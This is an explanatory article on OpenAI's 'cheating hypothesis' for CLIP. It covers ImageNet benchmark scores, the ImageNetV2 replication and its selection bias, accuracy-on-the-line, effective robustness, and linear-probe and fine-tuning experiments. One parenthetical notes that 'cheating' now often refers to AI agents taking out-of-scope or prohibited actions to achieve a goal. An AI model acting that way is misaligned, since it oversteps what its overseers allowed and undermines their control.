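# Do Benchmark Gains Reflect Real Generalisation? The "Cheating Hypothesis" and CLIP's Zero-Shot Evaluation

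## What the cheating hypothesis says

The cheating hypothesis is a conjecture about why image-recognition models score well on standard tests but do much worse on other pictures. It comes from OpenAI's 2021 blog post *CLIP*, which introduced the model of the same name. Most image models at the time were trained on labelled pictures from the same collection as their test pictures. CLIP could be tested without that training, and OpenAI argued that this made its scores more trustworthy.

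The puzzle behind the conjecture goes back to February 2015, when a team at Microsoft Research announced that its system had beaten people at ImageNet, a contest in naming what a photograph shows. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, against 5.1% for a human. Both are "top-5" error rates, where the contestant names five of 1,000 categories and is right if the official label is among them.

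The human error rate in that comparison, 5.1%, came from a single annotator. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that this person practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. With that many images, the standard error is nearly 0.6 percentage points, several times the machine's margin of 0.16. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong, and nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right category in the list. The contest also rewards specialist knowledge, since 120 of the categories are kinds of dog. He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people find easy to recognise.

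In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) looked for such errors by rendering 3D computer models of 30 objects from ImageNet categories, including a school bus, from many angles. Google's Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, named 83% of the renders correctly when the objects were in ordinary positions. When the researchers chose rotations and positions at random, it classified the median object correctly in roughly 3% of poses. Many of these poses, such as an upside-down bus, are seldom seen in real life, so the failure rate of roughly 97% does not measure how often the classifier would err on the road. However, the team also found real photographs on the internet that produced the same kind of mistake.

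In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues ran a similar test using only photographs. They had people pose household objects in their own homes, with the rotation, background and viewpoint chosen at random. On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, leading ImageNet models from 2012 to 2018 performed 40 to 45% worse than they had on ImageNet.

People seem to handle a change of test images better than models do. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people for a new, more careful comparison with models, and found that only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five. On the 590 object categories, human accuracy was still 4% higher than the best model's on ImageNet, and 10% higher on ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers built using ImageNet's original procedure.

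Newer models still show this weakness. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) found that most of the systems it tested failed on unusual poses, though Gemini 1.5 did very well, and that people who saw the pictures only briefly did no better than the networks. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which corrects ImageNet's labels and rescores models, finds that every model does worse on renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other depictions. *What's in Common?* (2025) describes models close to saturating the leaderboards for visual perception, and growing concern that those leaderboards are a poor guide to real-world settings.

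### What a test score measures

ImageNet is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The version used for the 2015 result has roughly 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. Its makers gathered the images from Flickr and other search engines and had crowdworkers check the labels. A model learns from the training set by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Developers then compare versions of the model on the validation set. The final test uses the test set, whose labels ImageNet's organisers keep private. They score entries on their own server.

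Holding images back in this way exposes a model that has merely memorised its training pictures. What else the score supports is a narrower matter than it looks, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set it out exactly. The score is an average over the n images in the test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its label. In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so R̂ is the share of mistakes. The aim is to estimate R(f), the average error the model would make on an unlimited supply of new images from the same distribution, meaning the same source and sampling process. R̂ is a good estimate of R if the test images are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough.

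Those conditions cover only new data from the same distribution. If nearly every school bus in ImageNet stands upright on a road, a model that relies on the road will do as well on the test set as it did in training, because the test photographs come from the same place and have roads in them too. Barbu and colleagues criticise ImageNet for often showing objects against typical backgrounds, in few rotations and from few viewpoints. Generalising to new ImageNet-like photographs is called in-distribution generalisation, while doing well on photographs from elsewhere is out-of-distribution generalisation. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from the first to the second as a separate inference, extrapolation, which needs its own evidence. When the new test data are freshly collected real images, as in ObjectNet, researchers speak of a natural distribution shift, to distinguish it from tests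 that blur or otherwise alter existing pictures.

### How CLIP works

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training. To train it, Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for text containing any of 500,000 terms, many of them common words and article titles from Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. They used the text in place of labels and did not sort the images into categories.

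CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar when the picture and text belong together, and less similar when they do not. Cosine similarity measures this as the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space.

At each step of training the researchers feed in a batch of 32,768 pairs. A batch that size contains 32,768 true pairings of image and text and more than a billion false ones. For image i, CLIP converts its similarity sᵢⱼ to every text j in the batch into a probability:

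p(text j | image i) = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

The sum runs over all the texts in the batch, and τ, a learned number, controls how sharply the best match stands out. The penalty for image i is the negative logarithm of the probability CLIP gives its true text, so it is near zero when that probability is high and large when it is low. The same penalty is calculated for each text against all the images, and training adjusts both encoders to lower the average penalty. The full run passed over the data 32 times. The team first tried training the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but gave that up because the model learned to recognise ImageNet's categories far more slowly that way.

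CLIP can then classify images without further training. To tell dogs from cats, the user supplies the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses whichever lies closer to the picture. For ImageNet, the user describes 1,000 categories instead of two. The wording matters because a bare category name can be ambiguous. "Boxer" could mean a breed of dog or an athlete, so for a dataset of pets the team added "a type of pet" to every description. On ImageNet, the best CLIP model's first guess was right 76.2% of the time. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's own images, even though CLIP used none of those labelled examples.

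### What "zero-shot" means here

OpenAI calls this procedure zero-shot evaluation, which means testing a model on a dataset without training it on that dataset's labelled examples. In computer vision, the term had usually meant recognising categories of object that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues say they use it more broadly, for unseen datasets. CLIP's training data almost certainly included captioned images of school buses. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and when the team searched for training data, it added every WordNet entry that was not already among its search terms. The search therefore covered ImageNet's categories by name.

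The broader sense of "zero-shot" comes from research on language models, where models such as GPT-2 had done tasks they were not trained to do. Radford and colleagues wanted to measure the same ability for images, but they concede that many image datasets are poorly suited to this because researchers built them mainly to compare methods. SVHN, a set of street numbers cut from Google Street View, clearly tests whether a model can read the numbers. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships, but they find it unclear what "real" task it measures. Its distribution is clear, since the pictures come from an older collection, TinyImages. A good zero-shot score on CIFAR-10 is therefore mostly evidence that CLIP can recognise familiar things in an unfamiliar kind of picture (robustness to distribution shift) rather than that it can learn a new task.

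For the cheating hypothesis this is no great loss. The failures that started the argument were failures to recognise familiar things in unfamiliar pictures.

### The conjecture and its two claims

Models do better on benchmarks than in real use, and OpenAI conjectures that this is because they "cheat" by training only for the benchmark score, like a student who passes an exam by studying only past papers. CLIP does not have to train on a benchmark's data, so OpenAI argues that it cannot cheat this way and that its scores are therefore "much more representative of its performance in the wild".

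The word is harsher than the charge. ImageNet's organisers published the training images for people to train on, and no one broke a rule by doing so. The past papers in the analogy are those training images, which resemble the test because they share its source; the answers to the test itself stayed hidden. (In 2026 "cheating" more often refers to AI agents breaking the rules of a task, a different matter, which the UK's AI Security Institute defines, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the goal.)

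OpenAI's few sentences contain a claim about causes and a claim about measurement, either of which could be true without the other.

According to the cheating hypothesis, fitting a model to a benchmark causes the gap between its score there and its performance elsewhere. A direct test would fit one model to the benchmark and check whether its score there rises more than its performance elsewhere. OpenAI ran a version of this test by fitting CLIP to ImageNet with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's fixed internal features. This raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost ten percentage points but did not raise its average accuracy on seven other datasets.

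The measurement claim is that zero-shot scores are a better guide to how a model will do on other pictures than the scores of models trained on the benchmark. OpenAI reports that zero-shot CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural distribution shift. But not being trained on ImageNet is only one of the ways CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet model. It also saw hundreds of times as many images, from far more varied sources, and learned from sentences instead of category numbers. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that any of these differences might explain the robustness, whether or not the model is later fine-tuned on ImageNet. If so, zero-shot CLIP's scores would still be a better guide than those of older models, but the causal claim could be wrong.

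It is also unclear what a score is supposed to represent, because "the wild" is not one distribution. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP gets 88%, which is worse than a basic statistical classifier working on the raw pixels. The team searched CLIP's training data and found almost nothing that looked like those digits. Nobody could have predicted the MNIST score from CLIP's ImageNet score, zero-shot or not. The measurement claim should therefore be limited to pictures of roughly the kinds that CLIP's training data cover, and how far those kinds extend is hard to know in advance. The paper calls it "a naive assumption" that a big enough dataset will leave nothing out.

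The exam analogy can support opposite remedies. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, uses a nearly identical analogy for models trained on web data, saying that a worse model may simply have "crammed better for the test". But its solution is the reverse of OpenAI's. Since nobody can be sure what such a model has already been trained on, the essay proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, so that all are equally prepared. This ranks models more fairly, but it would not show how well a model performs on pictures unlike those it was just trained on, which is what OpenAI wanted to know.

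The CLIP paper is more guarded than the blog post. It warns that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious patterns shared by its training data and the test data. These patterns predict the label but aren't part of what the label means. Some test images may also be among the 400 million training pairs. While developing CLIP, the team repeatedly checked its progress on full validation sets, which a true zero-shot setting would not allow. The paper also describes its main suite of 27 datasets as "undeniably co-adapted with the development and capabilities of CLIP".

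### Other ways a score can mislead

Those warnings point to ways a score can rise without a matching gain in generalisation, and these have little to do with fitting a model to one benchmark's training set. The simplest is sample contamination, where the training data contain test items or near-copies of them. Language models are also open to semantic contamination, where the training data contain a test question in different words, which a search for matching text may miss. Domain contamination is subtler. The training data contain no copies of the test items but do contain the kind of example that the test treats as new. For example, a test of whether a photo-trained model can handle sketches means little if the model also trained on sketches.

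A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset but not in general, such as the usual background of an animal. Shortcuts are one reason fitting to a single dataset can harm generalisation, though a model trained on the whole web can learn them too, because people everywhere photograph animals in similar places. Adaptive overfitting happens when developers try many models or settings and keep whichever does best on the same test set, so part of the winner's lead is luck.

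Leaked test items and adaptive overfitting mean that the test data are no longer independent of the model, so the score can be too high even as an estimate for new pictures from the same source. Independence still holds if a model has only fitted to ImageNet's distribution or relies on shortcuts in it. Its score is then accurate for ImageNet-like photographs and is misleading only if read as a measure of general visual ability.

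## Measuring whether ImageNet gains carry over to other images

Most papers on image recognition report accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, whose labels are public, rather than on the private test set. By 2019 developers had been comparing models on those images for years, so adaptive overfitting was a serious risk. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting a new test set, ImageNetV2, from the same source as the original images.

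### A new test set from the old recipe

Nearly all the validation images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the team searched Flickr for each category under its WordNet names. They mostly took photographs from the year after ImageNet's final release in July 2012, because the original searches might have used up the good pictures from earlier years. They sorted the results by upload date, since Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on models trained on ImageNet. This gave them 208,145 candidates, many of them unusable.

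To filter the candidates, the team used crowdworkers, as ImageNet had. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and ticked the ones that showed, for example, a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is the image's selection frequency. The grids also included original validation images, so the team could measure their selection frequencies too. For each category, the team then drew ten new images to match the distribution of selection frequencies among the old ones. If 40% of the old goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would as well. Before running any model, the team removed near-duplicates and looked at every image themselves. The finished set has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old ones.

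Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet, an influential early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance in the choice of 10,000 images could explain about one point of this. However, the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line describes the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

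Each point gained on the old set came with 1.11 points on the new one (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19), and this slope is the evidence against adaptive overfitting. Later models follow more rounds of tuning on the same validation images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most on new images, and the slope would be below 1. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would not change the slope.

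In the same experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points, with a slope of 1.69. A network trained to tell the new pictures from the old ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Nine graduate students who labelled the hardest pictures from both sets scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones on average, so whatever lowers the models' accuracy does not seem to affect people.

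### Were the new images harder?

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new ImageNet pictures were slightly harder than the old ones, so they built two more test sets from the same candidates to see how much difficulty could matter. When they took only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they took the ten most-ticked images in each category, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original set. Average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three new sets, even though the team had checked the labels in all of them.

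Matching the selection frequencies was meant to remove this problem, but ten workers give only a rough estimate of how easy a picture is. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this imprecision alone would make the new set harder. The paper compares this to matching coins. If you flip a pile of fair coins ten times each and keep those that land heads every time, their results will match those of two-headed coins, but about half will land tails on the next flip.

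In the same way, a mediocre photograph can happen to get ten generous workers. If s is an image's true selection frequency and ŝ the measured one, then

p(s | ŝ) ∝ p(ŝ | s) · p(s)

and p(s) differs between the two pools. The validation images had already survived one selection, while the Flickr candidates included many poor pictures, so a candidate measured at 0.75 probably has a lower true frequency than a validation image measured at 0.75. In the simplest model that Engstrom and colleagues give, the matched set is a blend of the two pools. With ten workers per image and their illustrative settings, 29% of the blend would follow the distribution of the unfiltered Flickr pool.

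To measure the real effect, they had 40 workers judge each image again. The old images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set was harder. Their setup differed somewhat from the original, but the bias also appears in Recht and colleagues' data. Rebuilding the test set from five workers' judgements instead of ten widens the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14.

Reweighting the new images by the better measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard correction for the remaining noise, brought it to 4.6, and an explicit statistical model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By the last estimate, the bias accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points. That estimate depends on the form of the model, but the other two methods also remove at least half of the drop. Engstrom and colleagues think even 3.6 may be too high, because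 they did not account for some workers being more generous than others.

The correction also lowers the slope to 1.01 ± 0.09, which weakens the argument based on it. There is still no clear sign of diminishing returns, but newer models no longer have a demonstrable advantage on new images.

Another part of the drop may come from the scoring. A photograph of a desk can show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, but ImageNet accepts only one answer. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) relabelled ImageNetV2 and found that 23.85% of its images have two valid labels and 24.03% have more than two. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) rescored 315 models, letting each give as many answers as the image has valid labels, and report that the gap between the old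 and new sets shrank substantially. This effect probably overlaps with the selection bias, since workers may well skip a picture in which the goldfish is one of several objects. The two corrections therefore should not simply be added together.

The remaining errors still matter, because a model should recognise a correctly labelled goldfish even when it is less typical. But the 12-point drop is a poor measure of how much accuracy ImageNet models lose on new pictures of equal difficulty.

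### The accuracy line

ImageNetV2's creators made it as similar to ImageNet as they could. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) also examined images that differ more from ImageNet, testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones trained on ImageNet's training images without any robustness technique, 86 that used a technique meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data. Some of the conditions were synthetic, such as blur or simulated snow, and seven were natural distribution shifts.

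OpenAI later tested CLIP on seven natural shifts too, but its list differs slightly from that of Taori and colleagues. They count each of two video datasets twice, once for accuracy on a chosen frame and once for the worst result among the neighbouring frames. The CLIP list counts each video dataset once and adds two sets of renditions, which Taori and colleagues cover only in an appendix. The table uses the CLIP list, and its last column gives the fraction of the variation in standard models' accuracy under each shift that a linear fit to their ImageNet accuracy explains.

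| Test set | Images | r² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New Flickr photographs, chosen by ImageNet's procedure | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects at random angles and in random places | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Video frames | 0.95 (chosen frames) |
| YTBB-Robust | Frames from YouTube videos | 0.83 (chosen frames) |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Bent line |
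| ImageNet-R | Renditions of 200 ImageNet categories | Appendix only |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | Appendix only |

For standard models, the ImageNet score predicts accuracy on several quite different test sets, although accuracy on them is lower than on ImageNet. ImageNet-A is an exception because its makers used a ResNet-50 to select the images. Models weaker than that ResNet-50 score close to chance, and above that level each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

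The line is straight only on a stretched scale. With plain percentages, Recht and colleagues' formula predicts that an older method scoring 35.1% on ImageNet, Fisher vectors, should get about 19% on ImageNetV2, but it actually gets 24.1%. Taori and colleagues therefore plot the logit of each accuracy p:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, going from 75% to 90% is as big a step as going from 50% to 75%, because each triples the odds of a right answer. The probit scale, which uses the bell curve instead of odds, works almost as well.

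Recht and colleagues offer a toy explanation for the straight line. Suppose each model has a skill s, each image has a difficulty, and difficulty in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a right answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, through the bell curve's cumulative function Φ, then the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy on any test set is a linear function of a model's skill, so plotting models' accuracies on one test set against their accuracies on another also gives a straight line. If the test sets differ only in average difficulty, every model scores lower on the harder one by the same amount on that scale, and the ranking stays the same. This account doesn't require any model to have overfitted. They present it as an illustration, not as the true cause.

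The pattern extends beyond ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours, and found fits of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line. They also count wildlife photographs from new camera traps as a success, but the fit was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and only 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

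### Effective robustness

The line changes what it means for a model to be robust. Suppose one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted test set, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5, and its small lead there may come entirely from being better at ImageNet. Taori and colleagues separate the two effects with a quantity called effective robustness:

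ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here acc_ID is model f's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc_OOD is its accuracy on the shifted one. β is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. It is calculated from a straight line fitted to the standard models on the logit scale, with the result converted back to a percentage. A standard model should have a ρ near zero.

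*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2. A standard model with 75% on ImageNet should therefore get about 63%, and Recht and colleagues' formula gives the same answer. CLIP loses about 6 points, so a CLIP model with 75% on ImageNet gets about 69%. Its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. A model that lost nothing would have an effective robustness of 12 points.

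Before CLIP, gains of this size on ImageNetV2 were unknown. Taori and colleagues found that robustness techniques mostly left models on the line, even techniques that worked well against synthetic changes. More training data sometimes helped. But one model trained on 300 million images still dropped 7.5 points, only slightly less than the expected 8.6, and another trained on the same images had a ρ slightly below zero.

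A high ρ does not by itself make a model useful, since a technique can lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a technique turns model f into model f′:

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, shows how ρ and τ can differ. On the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points. But τ averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 versions, so on average the network did better without adversarial training. τ has no obvious value for CLIP, because CLIP is not a modified version of an ImageNet model. Even ρ needs careful interpretation, since ImageNet accuracy does not mean quite the same thing for models trained on different data.

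Miller and colleagues also ran a small test relevant to the cheating hypothesis. ImageNet's categories cover all of CIFAR-10's, so they could test ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. These models lost some accuracy between the original CIFAR-10 test set and a replica, but less than models trained on CIFAR-10 did. Miller and colleagues conclude that the usual drop comes partly from fitting to CIFAR-10 and partly from the replica being harder for current models. Two CLIP models fell between the ImageNet models and the trend line for models trained on CIFAR-10.

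### Where the line breaks

Effective robustness depends on having a baseline to subtract, and some datasets do not provide one. Camelyon17 contains slides of breast cancer tissue, and its shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new one. A straight line also fits poorly for some synthetic changes. For ordinary random noise added to CIFAR-10 images, the fit was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning its pixel values varied together in the same way.

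On some data the relation reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of Camelyon17 models many times, with an extra penalty that pushed the copies to rely on different features. Past a certain point, the copies that did better on the hospitals seen in training did worse on the new one. They found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five other datasets. This can happen when a background goes with one category in the training data and with another in the shifted data, because relying on it then helps on the first and hurts on the second. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies could miss the pattern because they compared different architectures that had learned much the same things. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained normally for a fixed time and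 plotted them together, the inverse pattern disappeared.

Wrong labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative.

The line may also be partly due to the choice of test sets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular ones contain no shifts that would lower the accuracy of a model that uses misleading cues. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent groups of examples within such test sets that don't follow the line, although each set as a whole does. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at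 one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Searching a large test set for examples that break a trend will always turn up some, so the strength of this evidence depends on whether the examples in each group have something in common besides breaking the trend.

A higher ImageNet score predicts performance on practical tasks less reliably than the line suggests. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested models pretrained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets collected for practical tasks, such as classifying camera-trap or satellite images. On several of these datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better.

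A good result on one shifted test set may not carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examined this for language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It removed the part of each result that ordinary accuracy could explain, much as effective robustness does, and compared what was left across several shifted test sets. For the model OLMo2, doing better than expected on one test set did not reliably go with doing better than expected on the others.

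## What happened when CLIP was trained on ImageNet

To test the cheating hypothesis, OpenAI trained a classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's labelled images, then checked whether the higher ImageNet score came with higher scores on other test sets.

### CLIP before the extra training

The robustness gap is a model's accuracy on ImageNet minus its average accuracy on the seven natural distribution shifts in the table above. Some of these datasets cover only part of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so Radford and colleagues compare accuracy on each with ImageNet accuracy on the same categories. By this comparison, a ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, makes five times as many mistakes on the shifted images as on ImageNet's own.

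The best CLIP model has the same ImageNet accuracy as that ResNet-101, 76.2%, but loses much less accuracy on the shifted images. Zero-shot CLIP shrinks the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%, and every CLIP model the team tested had far higher effective robustness than standard models.

Some of this advantage comes from the wording of the answers. The two video datasets use broader categories than ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues scored an ordinary model by pooling its answers across the matching ImageNet categories. To label a picture "person", the model had to choose one of ImageNet's few categories of people: baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver. CLIP can compare the picture with the word "person" directly. Using each dataset's own category names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a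 few datasets. Even on ObjectNet, whose categories overlap closely with ImageNet's, it raised accuracy from 70.0% to 72.3%. This flexibility is useful, but it doesn't mean that CLIP recognises the contents of pictures any better.

The names also make one comparison in the CLIP paper easy to misread as a collapse in accuracy. On chosen frames from the YouTube dataset, the paper lists zero-shot CLIP at 95.2% and the ImageNet-trained classifier at 68.7%. The zero-shot figure relies on the dataset's own names, which a classifier with 1,000 fixed categories cannot use. When both used ImageNet's categories, training on ImageNet hardly changed accuracy on the two video sets.

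### Fitting a classifier to ImageNet

The zero-shot classifier and the trained one have nearly the same form. If g(x) is the image encoder's output for a picture x, both choose the category k with the highest score:

score_k(x) = w_k · g(x)

In zero-shot use, the weights w_k come from the text encoder. The team instead learned them from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. They did not change the image encoder, so any change in accuracy had to come from how the classifier used CLIP's features.

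Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, matching the best published result of 2018. Radford and colleagues estimate that a gain of that size represents roughly three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy on the seven distribution shifts fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. It clearly improved only on ImageNetV2, from 70.1% to 75.9%.

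The gain on ImageNetV2 rules out simple memorisation, since the classifier had learned something that holds for new photographs, provided they come from the same kind of source. But even on ImageNetV2, CLIP lost most of its advantage over standard models with the same ImageNet accuracy. By Recht and colleagues' formula, a standard model with 76.2% on ImageNet should score 64.4% on ImageNetV2, and one with 85.4% should score 74.6%. Zero-shot CLIP, with 76.2% on ImageNet, beat its predicted score by 5.7 points, while the trained classifier, with 85.4%, beat its predicted score by only 1.3.

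The team also trained classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per category. As the number of images grew, ImageNet accuracy rose and effective robustness fell. With the full training set, most of the effective robustness was gone. The classifier trained on 16 images per category matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust, so a high ImageNet score alone can't explain the lost robustness.

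However, unlike zero-shot CLIP, these classifiers have seen ImageNet's photographs and no longer have the written descriptions of the categories. Losing the descriptions lowers accuracy in itself, since a classifier trained on a handful of pictures does worse than CLIP does with none. By contrast, when five volunteers sorted cats and dogs into 37 breeds, their average accuracy rose from 54% to 76% after they had seen one example of each breed. So CLIP may have lost some of its robustness because the text was removed rather than because it was trained on ImageNet.

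### What the experiment supports

The blog post introduces the experiment with the words "To verify the 'cheating hypothesis'" and reports the result without qualification. In the paper, Radford and colleagues ask how ImageNet accuracy could rise so much without improving performance elsewhere. They ask whether the gain came mainly from spurious correlations, whether it was peculiar to CLIP, to ImageNet or to these seven test sets, and whether it would also happen if the whole network were trained. They write, "We do not have confident answers to these questions at this time." They still conclude, much as the post does but less firmly, that a shift towards zero-shot testing gives a more accurate assessment of performance.

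The experiment shows that a large benchmark gain can fail to carry over to other datasets. It is also better evidence about the effect of fitting than a comparison between CLIP and a ResNet, which differ in almost every respect, because it keeps the features the same and changes only the classifier on top. Someone choosing between the two classifiers by ImageNet score would pick the trained one, which scores much higher there but does worse on sketches.

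The result does not establish why CLIP's ImageNet score went up. The classifier may have learned spurious cues, such as typical backgrounds, or it may have learned ImageNet's labelling habits. When a photograph shows several objects, only one answer counts as correct, and a classifier trained on the labels can learn which kind of object is usually labelled. That would help on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but not on a sketch of a single object. It would be neither reliance on backgrounds nor better vision, and average accuracies cannot distinguish it from either.

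The experiment also leaves open whether zero-shot scores are unbiased. An ordinary model's gap compares its results on the kind of data it trained on with its results on other kinds. For zero-shot CLIP, ImageNet is also a different kind of data, so a smaller gap is partly to be expected. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, avoid calling ImageNet "in-distribution" for this reason. The choice of reference also affects how robust CLIP looks. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, cite a study by Shi and colleagues that used a collection of captioned photographs as a second reference alongside ImageNet. Measured that way, no model in the study, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the rest.

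### Training the whole network

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that the effect is not limited to CLIP. They took image classifiers trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet, meaning they continued the training on this new data. They measured effective robustness after each pass through the training images. It rose, peaked partway through and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks that started from random weights never had a significant amount.

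Unlike in OpenAI's experiment, the models' accuracy on shifted images kept rising while their effective robustness shrank. By the end, they did only as well on those images as standard models with the same ImageNet score. Earlier in fine-tuning, they had also correctly classified some images that standard models got wrong. Every standard model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. At its peak, the best JFT model got 237 of these right, about a tenth, and the researchers looked through all 237 without finding a pattern. By the end of fine-tuning, its answers overlapped with those of standard models about as much as the standard models' answers overlapped with one another.

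Andreassen and colleagues have evidence that forgetting does not fully explain the loss of effective robustness. They took a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to recognise CIFAR-10's ten classes, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet pictures into the new training, accuracy fell only to 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it had without them. Reusing the old category labels or changing the order of easy and hard examples did not help either.

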